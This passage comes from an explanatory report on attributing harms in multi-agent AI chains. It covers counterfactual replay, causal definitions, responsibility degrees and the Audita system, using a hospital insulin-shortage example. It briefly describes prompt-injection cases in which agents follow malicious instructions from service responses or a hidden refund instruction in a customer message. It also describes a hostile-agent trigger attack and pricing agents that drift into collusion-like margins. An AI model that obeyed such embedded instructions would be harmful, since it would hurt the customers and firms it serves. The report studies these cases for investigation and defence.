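Some of the latest work mainly reduces the computation needed. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) picks out the steps that contributed to the final result and replaces repeated text with references. With two different models, it used 66% to 90% fewer tokens than the most accurate competing method and found the right step more often, by 2 to 3 percentage points. That could matter if there are too many incidents to investigate each one closely.

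High scores can also reflect how a benchmark was built. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite an audit of existing benchmarks in which always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. That rule is less successful on Who&When, but other simple rules can still do well there. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a rule that looks for error messages, repetition and drift from the task. On the human-designed teams' logs, the rule and GPT-4o, an older model, each found the right step 17.2% of the time. GPT-4o was clearly better on the shorter logs.

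### Why a plausible reading is not a test

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object to having a model identify the decisive step just by reading the log. The benchmarks define that step by what would have happened if someone had corrected it, which the model can only guess, so it can't tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite earlier research in which agents' failures to check their work were also common in runs that succeeded, so finding such a failure in the log of a harm doesn't show that it caused the harm.

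Their own analysis of finished runs shows how a pattern can mislead. They used ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs that test whether agents act on malicious instructions, to check whether such instructions are more dangerous in a response from an outside service than in local files. Service responses carried the instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried them in 84.6% of all the tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files. The uncertainty range ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data could not show that either route was more dangerous.

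The insulin investigators could make the same mistake. They might find a low forecast before every shortage and blame the forecasts, even though the hospital receives a forecast before every order and most forecasts are low. Reading the logs can help investigators decide which actions to test, but to establish that an action mattered, they need to compare what happened with what happens when that action is different.

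### Counterfactual replay

Counterfactual replay re-runs a recorded episode with one action changed. Investigators restore the situation just before the action, change the action, let the agents continue and see whether the outcome is different. Since a language model may respond differently each time, they have to repeat the replay and compare how often the harm occurs.

Suppose the distributor agrees to re-run its agent 100 times with the hospital's full order and 100 times with the reduced one. If the agent cancels the delivery 97 times with the reduced order and 5 times with the full one, the hospital's reduction made a large difference. If it cancels 97 times with the reduced order and 96 times with the full one, the reduction hardly mattered, even if it looks suspicious in the log.

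Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, built an open-source tool for such tests. It treats a run as a chain of decisions, each of which depends on what the agent has seen so far, and offers five kinds of change:

| Change | How it could apply to the insulin order |
|---|---|
| Redraw an action from the same model | Let the hospital's agent decide again |
| Force a particular action | Keep the order at full size |
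| Replace the result of a tool | Return a different stock level |
| Edit what the agent has seen | Remove the forecast |
| Switch models from that step on | Finish the order with another model |

The tool relies mainly on redrawing. If an agent makes a bad decision where it would usually make a good one, redrawing that decision will usually prevent the harm. But the later steps also run again, with new random choices, so redrawing an early, irrelevant step can also prevent the harm by giving the agent another chance at the decision that matters.

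Shah's solution is to choose the latest step at which redrawing still has a clear effect, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. He calls this the point of commitment. In his example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Redrawing the decision may prevent the refund, but redrawing the next step would probably change little because the agent has already decided. The point of commitment is therefore the decision, even though issuing the refund does the damage.

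Shah tested the method on small artificial models whose causes he had set himself, and it found those causes. His demonstrations used mock tools, so they didn't affect any real refunds.

An alternative is to replace a suspect step with a better one. *CausalFlow* (2026) asks a language model for several minimal corrections to a step, tries each, and holds the step responsible if the run succeeds with any of them. This can reveal a remedy that redrawing would rarely produce. But an agent whose behaviour varies between runs might succeed on a second attempt for reasons unrelated to the correction, and each additional correction gives it another chance to do so. *AgenTracer* also uses counterfactual replay, but to produce labelled failures for training a small model that reads logs.

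Canale and Soulis measured how often a rerun succeeds by luck. They collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, from agents handling refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in a simulated online shop. They asked 13 models to choose one step in each run and one replacement action. Five times, the software restored the exact state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent finish. It then did the same with the agent's original action as a placebo, and subtracted the placebo's success rate from the replacement's.

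The placebo was necessary because the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time even when the software restored a run at a random step and repeated the original action. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, though its lead over the other models could be due to chance.

In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Most models replaced the email, and the best replacements led to success in all five continuations, compared with one of five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, and no continuation with the changed refund succeeded, compared with three of five with the original. Someone reading the log might find it reasonable to blame either the email or the refund.

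The models whose diagnoses most often matched the others' were not always the best at repair. GPT-6 Astra chose the step most popular with the other models more often than any rival, but came eighth at fixing the failures. Canale and Soulis note that their score measures whether an intervention works, which may not identify the original cause. A supervisor at the distributor might have saved the insulin delivery by overruling the cancellation, even if the hospital's cut had prompted that cancellation.

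### Three ways to measure an effect

Even with a perfect replay, investigators have to decide what should happen after the step they change. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, by Ajay Mahale, sets out three measures that differ in how they treat those later steps. Each measure resamples the action at one step and compares the average outcome with the original outcome.

- **The total effect with fresh randomness** lets every later step decide again, using new random draws. This is what Shah's tool measures.
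- **The total effect with fixed randomness** also lets every later step decide again, but with the random draws from the original run.
- **The direct effect** makes every later step repeat its original action, whatever the redrawn step did.

Let $a_k$ be the action at step $k$, $a_k'$ the redrawn action, $Y$ the outcome of a re-run and $y$ the original outcome. Let $a_{>k}$ stand for the actions after step $k$ and $u_{>k}$ for the random draws behind them. The expression $do(\ldots)$ means that someone sets a value instead of leaving it to the agent, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many re-runs. The three measures are then

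$$\text{TE}_{\text{fresh}}(k) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(a_k := a_k')] - y$$

$$\text{TE}_{\text{fixed}}(k) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(a_k := a_k'),\ u_{>k} \text{ as in the original run}] - y$$

$$\text{DE}(k) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(a_k := a_k'),\ a_{>k} \text{ as in the original run}] - y$$

Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect with fixed randomness gives the part of the effect that passes through later decisions. If the hospital's cut mattered only because it led the distributor to cancel, its direct effect would be zero and its whole effect would pass through the cancellation.

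### A chain of four steps

Mahale compares the measures on an artificial chain in which every action is either 0 or 1:

- $a_0$ is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- $a_1$ is also a coin flip. It represents the retrieval of some information and is the decisive step.
- $a_2$ is another coin flip that affects nothing.
- $a_3$ carries out the decision. It copies $a_1$ if a random draw $u_3$ between 0 and 1 is below 0.9, and otherwise does the opposite.

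The outcome depends equally on the retrieval and the execution:

$$y = 0.5\,a_1 + 0.5\,a_3$$

In the original run, the actions were 0, 1, 1 and 1, and $u_3$ was 0.77. The outcome was therefore 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

With fresh randomness, redrawing the inert step $a_0$ reruns all the later steps. The retrieval becomes a new coin flip, so both it and the execution average 0.5. The average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, an effect of −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval has the same effect, because it also replaces the original retrieval with a coin flip.

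Redrawing the other inert step, $a_2$, leaves the retrieval at 1 but re-runs the execution, which may then go wrong. The execution is 1 in 90% of re-runs, so the average outcome is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, an effect of −0.05. Redrawing the execution itself gives the same result.

With fixed randomness, redrawing either inert step changes nothing, because the later steps use their original draws and make the same choices. Redrawing the retrieval still changes the outcome half the time. When the retrieval comes out as 0, the execution copies it because $u_3$ is still 0.77, and the outcome changes from 1 to 0. The average outcome is 0.5, so the effect is −0.50.

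To measure the direct effect of the retrieval, we hold the execution at 1. The outcome is then 1 when the retrieval comes out as 1 and 0.5 when it comes out as 0. The average is 0.75, an effect of −0.25. This is half of the retrieval's total effect, and the other half passes through the execution.

| Step | Role | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, fixed randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
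| $a_0$ | Inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| $a_2$ | Inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | Execution | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Mahale proves that $a_0$ and the retrieval have the same effect on this chain when every run uses fresh randomness, so the tie isn't specific to this run, and no cut-off for effect size could separate them. More re-runs would only measure the tie more precisely.

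Shah's rule avoids blaming $a_0$ by selecting the latest step with a clear effect, but it doesn't select the retrieval either. Mahale applied it to 60 runs of the chain, and it selected the execution every time. In 52 of those runs, the retrieval had the largest effect with fixed randomness. He regards neither answer as wrong. Shah's rule finds the point at which the outcome became inevitable, while the effect with fixed randomness shows which step's own action made the difference. Investigators need to say which they mean, particularly if the two steps belong to different firms.

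### When the decisive step scores zero

Fixed randomness makes inert steps score zero, but a zero doesn't prove that a step is inert. In about one run in ten, $u_3$ is 0.9 or more and the execution does the opposite of the retrieval. If the retrieval was 1 in such a run, the execution was 0 and the outcome was 0.5.

If investigators redraw the retrieval and get 0, the unchanged $u_3$ makes the execution 1, and the outcome is again 0.5. The loss from the retrieval cancels the gain from the execution, so the retrieval's total effect is zero, even though it changed the execution and contributed directly to the outcome. The effect with fresh randomness is also zero, because the average outcome of 0.5 equals the original. Only the direct effect shows the retrieval's influence. With the execution held at 0, the outcome is 0.5 or 0, which averages 0.25, so the direct effect is −0.25.

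The zero correctly shows that a different retrieval would not have changed the final score on that occasion, so the retrieval was not a but-for cause of it. It would be wrong to conclude that the retrieval did nothing, or that it would be harmless in another run. To tell whether the retrieval had no effect or had effects that cancelled out, investigators would need to know the original random draw or also measure the direct effect.

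The two routes cancelled exactly only when Mahale gave them equal weight. He kept equal weights because they are the worst case for his measure. Real agents may rarely produce exactly zero, but two opposing influences could still make the total effect misleadingly small.

Redrawing also can't detect the influence of a step that always makes the same choice. If the execution copied the retrieval every time, redrawing the execution would always return the original action and every measured effect would be zero. Mahale therefore wants investigators to check how often the redrawn action differs from the original. If it never does, they have not tested the step and would have to force a different action to test it.

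The direct effect also has a weakness, which is that it can describe a run that would hardly ever happen. When the redrawn retrieval is 0, holding the execution at 1 requires a mismatch that the chain produces only 10% of the time. In the insulin case, investigators might have to imagine the distributor cancelling a full order that its agent would almost always have accepted.

Opposing influences also make it harder to say how much of an effect passed through later steps. A document might favour approving a loan but also cause a later check to raise an alarm. In a version of the chain where the routes oppose each other, the retrieval has a total effect of +0.30 with fixed randomness and a direct effect of −0.10. The part that passes through the execution is +0.40, or 133% of the total. That percentage would be confusing on its own, so investigators should report the effects themselves.

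Mahale checked all these measures only on constructed chains. These checks show that the formulas and software work as he intended when the causes are already known. He also published a design for testing whether the records companies keep identify the steps that mattered, but he had no live regulated system on which to run the test. How well his measures work on long runs by real agents therefore remains unknown.

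### Keeping the randomness fixed

The chain uses one random draw per step, while a language model uses one for each token, or piece of text. The model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the draw determines which one it picks. Changing an earlier action changes those probabilities, so the same draw may pick a different token.

Suppose an agent can write "keep", "cut" or "cancel". In the original run their probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, and after the change they are 40%, 30% and 30%. If the software stacks the options in that order between 0 and 1, it picks them as follows:

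| Option | Draws that pick it originally | Draws that pick it after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Cut | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Cancel | 0.8 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |

The same draw gives the same word if it falls below 0.4, between 0.5 and 0.7, or above 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. A draw of 0.75 turns "cut" into "cancel", even though the probability of "cut" hasn't changed.

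A better method, called maximal coupling, makes the two runs agree as often as their probabilities allow. That limit is the sum of the smaller of each option's two probabilities, which here is 40% + 30% + 20% = 90%. The method needs the original probabilities as well as the new ones, which Mahale estimates would take one extra pass through the model at each step of the replay.

The gap can be much wider with more options. In one of Mahale's simulations with 32 possible tokens, maximal coupling made the runs agree 82% of the time and reusing the draw only 41%. With 100,000 possible tokens and a similar change in the probabilities, reusing the draw gave agreement as low as 0.4%. The probabilities were artificial, so the figures would differ for an actual model. Still, if an investigator only reuses the original random numbers, the runs could differ almost as much as if the numbers were new,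 and steps that had no effect could appear to matter.

### What prevents an exact replay

Before changing anything, investigators should check that an unchanged replay reproduces the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed several replay methods and found no report of how often this happens for any of them. They also found that a check can easily give false reassurance.

In one experiment, researchers saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. Each restored copy matched its saved state exactly and used the same seed, the number that determines a computer's sequence of random numbers. Five copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

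The saved state did not include how far the original run had got through the sequence of random numbers, so all the copies started from the same wrong place. Once the researchers saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the original run. The final scores had been the same throughout, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem.

Recording the software's randomness isn't enough to reproduce a model's output if the model runs on a busy server. In a 2025 test that Mahale describes, Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose the most probable token, leaving no random draw to reproduce. The lab got 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens and began to diverge at the next one.

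The cause was the load on the server. Servers process several requests together, and the size of the group can affect the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. A tiny difference can decide between two almost equally probable tokens, and the answers differ from then on. With software designed to give the same results for any group size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

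Mahale recommends such software instead of running requests one at a time. Du and Chen disagree, arguing that processing requests together can prevent an exact match even with that software. They run replays one by one on an otherwise idle server, with a fixed copy of the model. Shah also found that a local model with a fixed seed could replay exactly when it handled one request at a time. The hospital could follow this advice if it ran its own model, but a customer of a model vendor can't clear the vendor's servers or recreate their load at 10:00 that morning.

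For hosted models, the practical option is to run many replays and report an uncertainty range and how often the replayed actions match the originals. Mahale adds that nobody should report an effect smaller than the variation between unchanged replays. If re-running the distributor's agent unchanged alters the outcome 10% of the time, a difference of five percentage points after removing the hospital's cut is little evidence that the cut affected the outcome.

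A vendor may also have retired the model by the time anyone investigates. It took about four months to trace the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents, and tracing a harm that leads to a lawsuit could take years. Investigators could try a newer model, but that would show only what the newer model does with the same information. Even the same model may behave slightly differently after a change of hardware or supporting software.

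The agent's surroundings change as well. If the distributor's agent read freight prices from a web page, investigators need the page as it was when the agent read it. If they used today's prices, they would be changing both the hospital's order and the freight prices, and couldn't tell which had altered the result. A saved copy of the page solves this only if the re-run agent requests the same page, and after a different decision it might look up something that nobody saved.

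Restoring the surroundings also means deciding which consequences of an action to undo. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that if an error changed the world, correcting only the agent's record of it creates a situation that could never have occurred. For example, the hospital's agent might see a record of a full order while the order system still held the reduced one. They also describe a study in which agents tried to fix a series of software bugs. The success rate per bug was 58.9% when researchers restored correct code between bugs and 36.5% when agents continued from their own earlier code. The state an agent leaves behind can therefore greatly affect later results, even if its later decisions are sound.

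Some actions are unsafe to repeat. For example, re-running the distributor's agent with its real tools could cancel another patient's medicine. Investigators therefore need a simulated delivery system, and their results will depend on how closely it imitates the real one.

When a chain crosses firms, the hardest obstacle may be that another firm won't re-run its agent. The distributor might fear exposing its prices or instructions, or discovering that its agent was at fault. The hospital can still re-run its purchasing agent to learn how much the forecast influenced the cut, but it can't learn how the distributor's agent would have responded to a full order.

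If the hospital instead keeps the distributor's recorded cancellation in every re-run, the ward runs out of insulin however much the hospital orders. The hospital's cut then appears to have made no difference, even if it caused the cancellation, because the re-runs measure only the cut's direct effect and leave out whatever it led other firms to do.

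## Harms with several causes, or none at fault

Even if every firm in the insulin case lets investigators re-run its agent, removing one action at a time may suggest that no action made a difference, when the agents plainly left the ward without insulin. The but-for test fails in several kinds of case, and lawyers and computer scientists have developed tests that handle most of them better.

### Where the but-for test fails

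The simplest failure is overdetermination, where two or more actions were each enough to cause the harm. Suppose the distributor cancelled the insulin delivery and the carrier reassigned the van before either had heard from the other. Undoing only one of these actions would not have got the insulin to the ward, because the delivery needed both the order and the van. Neither action is therefore a but-for cause, and each firm can truthfully say that the ward would have run out anyway.

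In pre-emption, one action causes the harm before a second can. Suppose the distributor cancelled at 10:00, and at 10:05 another customer offered the carrier a better-paid load. The carrier's agent would have accepted the load even if the insulin had still needed the van. The ward would therefore have run out of insulin even without the cancellation, so the cancellation again fails the but-for test. But the cancellation had already freed the van by 10:05, so the carrier's agent did not deprive the hospital of a delivery by accepting the load.

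An omission leaves no entry in the log. Suppose the distributor had agreed to query any sudden drop in orders for an essential drug, but its agent accepted the hospital's reduced order without asking. If a query would have corrected the order in time, the failure to query is a but-for cause. Investigators who test only logged actions will miss it. They also can't test every action that someone could have taken, such as the carrier phoning the hospital, so they need to know what each organisation was supposed to do.

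### Tests that allow for several causes

Du and Chen take the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") from a 1985 article by the legal scholar Richard Wright. Under this test, an action is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without it. In the overdetermined case, the cancellation and the reassignment were each enough alone, so each forms a sufficient set of one and counts as a cause.

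Pre-emption is harder for this test to handle. The other customer did make an offer at 10:05, and that offer would have been enough to take the van from the hospital. On a literal reading of the test, the offer seems to count as a cause of the shortage, although it changed nothing.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl start instead from equations that describe how each event depends on others. They have revised their definition of a cause more than once, and Du and Chen use the version that Halpern (2015) gives in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. A set of events $X$ caused an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

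1. $X$ and $\varphi$ both happened.
2. There is a set of other facts $W$ such that, if those facts stay as they actually were and $X$ changes, $\varphi$ does not happen.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, let $\varphi(x, w)$ be 1 if the equations make the outcome happen when $X$ has the values $x$ and $W$ has the values $w$, and 0 if they don't. The second condition is then

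$$\varphi(x', w) = 0$$

where $x'$ stands for some changed values of $X$ and $w$ for the actual values of $W$. The background circumstances stay as they were. If $W$ is empty and $X$ is a single event, this is the ordinary but-for test.

For the overdetermined case, let $C$ be 1 if the distributor cancels, $R$ be 1 if the carrier reassigns the van, and $S$ be 1 if the ward runs short. Either event is enough, so

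$$S = \max(C, R)$$

Changing either $C$ or $R$ alone leaves $S$ at 1, but changing both makes $S$ 0. The pair is therefore the cause, and each event is part of that cause. If the shortage had required both events, the equation would have been $S = \min(C, R)$, and each event would have been a cause by itself.

The pre-emption case needs two more variables. Let $L$ be 1 if the better-paid offer arrives, and $G$ be 1 if the carrier takes the van off the insulin delivery to accept the offer. $G$ is 1 only if the offer arrives and the distributor has not cancelled, and $S = \max(C, G)$. In fact the distributor cancelled and the offer arrived, so $G$ was 0. If investigators hold $G$ at 0 and undo the cancellation, there is no shortage, so the cancellation is a cause. Undoing the offer never makes a difference while the cancellation stands, so the offer is not a cause.

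This answer depends on including $G$. If the model omits it and uses $S = \max(C, L)$, the same events look overdetermined and the offer becomes part of the cause. Halpern shows the same effect in an example where two children throw rocks at a bottle and the equations must record whose rock hit it. Firms with money at stake would have good reason to argue over which equations to use.

Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to prove a definition of cause right, and can only show that it is useful. He also describes a case in which his definition, used alone, gives an odd answer. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. By the definition, the antidote caused the victim to survive, although there would have been no poison without it. A similar puzzle could arise if one firm's agent skipped a safety check because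 another firm's agent was already making it. Halpern's remedy is to add assumptions about what normally happens, but the parties could dispute those too.

The NESS test and the Halpern-Pearl approach often agree. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test matches an earlier Halpern-Pearl definition. Du and Chen prove that the test picks out the same causes as the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition in all the scenarios they constructed.

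### Why the degrees need not add up to one

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, go further and give each cause a degree of responsibility:

$$\frac{1}{N + 1}$$

$N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that cause. Anything that is not a cause gets 0.

In the overdetermined insulin case, the shortage did not depend on the cancellation, because the van had also been reassigned. With one change, leaving the van with the delivery, the shortage would have depended on the cancellation. So $N$ is 1 and the cancellation's degree is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the reassignment's degree is also 1/2.

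These halves are not shares of the harm, and they add up to 1 only by coincidence. If the shortage had required both actions, each would have had a degree of 1, for a total of 2. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election won by 5 votes to 4, where each of the five winning votes has a degree of 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote was decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6 and the total is 11/6.

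The degrees of responsibility can also add up to less than one. Chockler and Halpern give a degree of 1/2 to the child whose rock broke the bottle and 0 to the child whose rock arrived too late. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) adds that the 1/2 depends on which hypothetical changes the investigator allows. A degree therefore measures how close the outcome came to depending on one action, and nobody should use it to divide damages.

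The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew or intended. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which averages a person's responsibility over the situations that person thought possible. For example, ten marksmen fire, knowing that only one of them has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

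### How Audita assigns causes

Du and Chen's system, Audita, applies these ideas to accidents involving AI agents, robots and their human supervisors. It needs a signed record in which each sender lists the messages it acted on and the effect its command should have. It then works in three stages:

1. **Gate.** It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, such as an order to a robot that a supervisor halted in time.
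2. **Grade.** It finds the smallest sets of remaining commands that meet the Halpern-Pearl definition and calculates a degree for each.
3. **Replay.** It re-runs the incident with each supposed cause changed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a set margin.

The degree for a cause $X$ that depends on holding the facts $W$ fixed is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

where the bars count the items in each set. For the cancellation and reassignment together, this gives 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2, as before. A party receives the highest degree of any cause that includes one of its messages, so it can't lower its score by splitting one command into several.

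If investigators can reproduce the original run exactly, the replay gives a definite answer. With hosted models, Audita compares many re-runs and allows for chance. At 95% confidence, Du and Chen's formula would require the observed fall in risk to exceed the margin by about 30 percentage points with 100 re-runs of each version, or about 9 points with 1,000. The method is designed to avoid wrong accusations, even at the risk of missing causes, so on hosted models it could miss causes with moderate effects.

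Audita also compares each party's conduct with a list of duties, which is how it handles omissions. If a supervisor had a duty to send a halt and didn't, the missing halt goes into the analysis as an event that investigators can change. For each party, the verdict then covers separately which duties applied, whether the party breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm resulted. For example, if a distributor's agent skipped a required check that would have found nothing, it would have breached a duty without causing the shortage.

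The separation also protects parties that caused harm while following the rules. Du and Chen describe an attack in which a hostile agent issues a harmful command only if it has received a certain message from an innocent party. The innocent message is then a but-for cause of the harm, and a perfect replay would confirm it. In 600 simulated incidents of this attack and a related one, the innocent party's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found it in breach.

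This protection depends on the quality of the list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. Whoever writes the duties therefore greatly influences who appears to be at fault, and firms that share a chain of agents would need to agree on those duties before anything went wrong.

### How accurate Audita is

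Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language-model agents solving mathematical word problems. One agent planned, three produced solutions, another combined their answers and the last verified the result. The researchers introduced faults and compared the degrees of responsibility each method assigned to the correct ones. A method's error is the sum of the differences across all the parties.

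| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Change one step at a time (as in CausalFlow and Shah's tool) | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to the correct solutions | 0.170 |
| Audita without access to them | 0.159 |

Shapley values divide an effect by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. They were the strongest alternative, and their error was lower than Audita's with the smallest model tested (0.041 against 0.111).

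In 138 of the 145 harmful runs, the correct answer included both a solver and the agent that combined the solutions, because the combining agent had a duty that would have prevented the harm if fulfilled. A method that names only one culprit leaves out the other. But without its duties, Audita did no better than the tools that change one step at a time, so its advantage on this test came from the duties and not from its more refined account of causation.

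The second test, CulpaBench, uses more than 1,000 simulated accidents in a facility where people and robots work together. Audita made no errors on any of the five main causal structures, with 300 accidents for each. The language-model judges' average errors ranged from 0.30 to 0.34, depending on how they read the log. Changing one step at a time failed completely on overdetermined accidents, giving each of the two causes a degree of 0 instead of 1/2, for an error of 1.

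Two of the structures had identical transcripts. In one, both commands took effect, while in the other a lock stopped the second command from reaching the machine. Any method that used only the transcript had to give the same answer for both and be wrong about one.

Du and Chen also included 300 accidents that nobody had caused, because the harm came from the surroundings. Audita blamed no one for these, but the judges blamed someone every time, even though their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. In another 74 accidents, a machine struck a worker because nobody had sent the required halt. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list of candidates included the party that should have sent it. The main model in the study was Qwen2.5-72B, which is old by 2026 standards, so a current model might blame someone less often.

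Du and Chen calculated the benchmark's correct answers from Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which Audita also calculates. They wrote the two programs separately, so Audita's perfect scores are good evidence that it applies the theory correctly. The scores can't show that the theory is right, for instance that two sufficient causes each deserve half the responsibility.

The benchmark also leaves out the hardest kind of pre-emption, in which a back-up, like the carrier's agent in the insulin case, would have acted if the real cause hadn't. In the benchmark's pre-emption accidents, a supervisor has already stopped the first command, so removing the later command prevents the harm and the but-for test works.

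Du and Chen based their scenarios on 42 public records of robot accidents, and none of the accidents was overdetermined. Where several things had gone wrong, all of them had been necessary for the accident, so the but-for test would have identified each one as a cause. Overdetermination may be more common among AI agents, since several agents that run on the same model could make the same mistake at once, but this is a guess.

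Audita also needs to be able to re-run events and to have fairly few candidate causes to test. On the static Who&When logs, a reduced version identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, no better than the judges. In the simulated facility, an analysis took 0.92 seconds with eight candidate causes and 62 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each extra candidate. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about 47 days.

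### When prices rise because agents react to each other

Audita requires the harm to happen at a specific moment, so it does not cover harms that build up gradually. Feedback among agents often causes such harms. Each agent's action changes what the others do, and their reactions then affect that agent, much as selling increased trading volume in the flash crash and the higher volume led to more selling.

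Loops are also a problem for the Halpern-Pearl definition, which Halpern restricts to equations without them. Investigators can get around this by treating an agent's action at each moment as a separate event. One petrol station's price at noon might affect a rival's price at 12:05, which affects the first station's price at 12:10. But this produces thousands of tiny causes and may not explain why prices stay high. Investigators can learn more by comparing places where the agents interact to places where they don't.

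Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did this in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations. AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. The researchers could not see which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. According to an article of the same name by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), a station counted as an adopter if at least two of four such changes appeared within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test.

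Adopting stations might have differed from others in ways that also affected their profits. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many of its brand's stations had adopted, since head office was unlikely to base its decision on one station's circumstances. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. Stations without local competitors saw no such rise. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%.

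The size of the effect is uncertain. A draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) gives 38% for areas with two stations, while MSI (2024), which hosted a talk by Ershov, gives 30% for areas with two or three. The pattern was the same throughout, and the draft offers a plausible explanation. Once both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, so undercutting no longer won customers. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted it, which suggests the software had to learn this.

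Researchers disagree about how well this evidence generalises. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) says there is substantial evidence that pricing algorithms raise real prices, but notes that almost all research on algorithms that learn to collude covers only two firms, and that collusion becomes harder with more firms. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) says direct evidence is scarce. In the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm, and there was only limited evidence that it encouraged collusion. They often overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices. Firms lose that check if they leave their agents alone, as the software's developers say most adopters do.

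### What it means for an interaction to cause harm

The German results give a fairly exact meaning to the claim that an interaction caused a harm. Let $m_{00}$ be the margin if neither of two stations adopts the software, $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the margin if only one does, and $m_{11}$ the margin if both do. The effect of the interaction is

$$I = m_{11} - m_{10} - m_{01} + m_{00}$$

The interaction is the joint effect minus the effects of each station adopting alone. If the ordinary margin is 100, the 2021 draft's figures give 138 − 100 − 100 + 100 = 38, so the whole increase comes from the interaction.

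The stations' individual decisions still had an effect. If either station had not adopted, the margin would presumably have stayed at 100, so each station's decision is a but-for cause with a degree of 1, given what the other did. Shapley values would assign 19 to each station, which is a reasonable way to split the number but adds no information about what happened. Whether both firms should be liable for the full amount is a separate, legal matter.

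These figures are also averages over many areas. They show what tends to happen when every station adopts the software, but a rise at any one station could have had another cause. Halpern distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes cancer", from claims about what caused one person's illness, and the German study supports only the general kind.

A shared supplier can make separate decisions look like an interaction. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* argues that when competitors hand rapid decisions to the same software provider, its software turns common information into similar behaviour. The provider's design is then itself a cause, and changing it might stop the harm even if the competitors respond to one another as before. Clark and Ershov could not tell whether the German stations used the same software. Finding out who supplied each agent is therefore an early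 step for investigators.

Drivers pay more in such a case, but it is quite possible that nobody did anything wrong. Clark and Ershov think that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law in most countries, because the law is concerned with communication between competitors. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) likewise notes that collusion which algorithms reach without an agreement does not breach the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing.

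Each agent's contribution can still be stated when there are many agents, but it depends on how the agents would have reacted to each other. Suppose a distributor has 1,100 packs of insulin, and 20 hospitals normally order 50 each. One morning, each hospital's agent detects that stock is falling and orders 60. The orders total 1,200, and some wards run short. No single hospital's extra order is a but-for cause, because without it the total would still have been 1,190. Nine other hospitals would have had to order normally for the shortage to have depended on any one hospital's extra order, so each hospital has a degree of responsibility of 1/10.

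That calculation assumes that each agent would have ordered 60 whatever the others did. Suppose instead that the agents ordered in turn, and each ordered extra only because the one before it had. If any agent had ordered 50, every agent after it would have done the same. Undoing any one of the first eleven extra orders would therefore have prevented the shortage, so each of those eleven is a but-for cause with a degree of 1. The distributor's log would contain the same 20 orders at the same times in both cases.

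## When the cause cannot be recovered

Even if investigators obtain every log that the four firms in the insulin case kept, and every entry is accurate, they may not be able to find out why the ward ran out, because two different causes could have left the same entries. A better analyst or AI model would have no more evidence for choosing between them.

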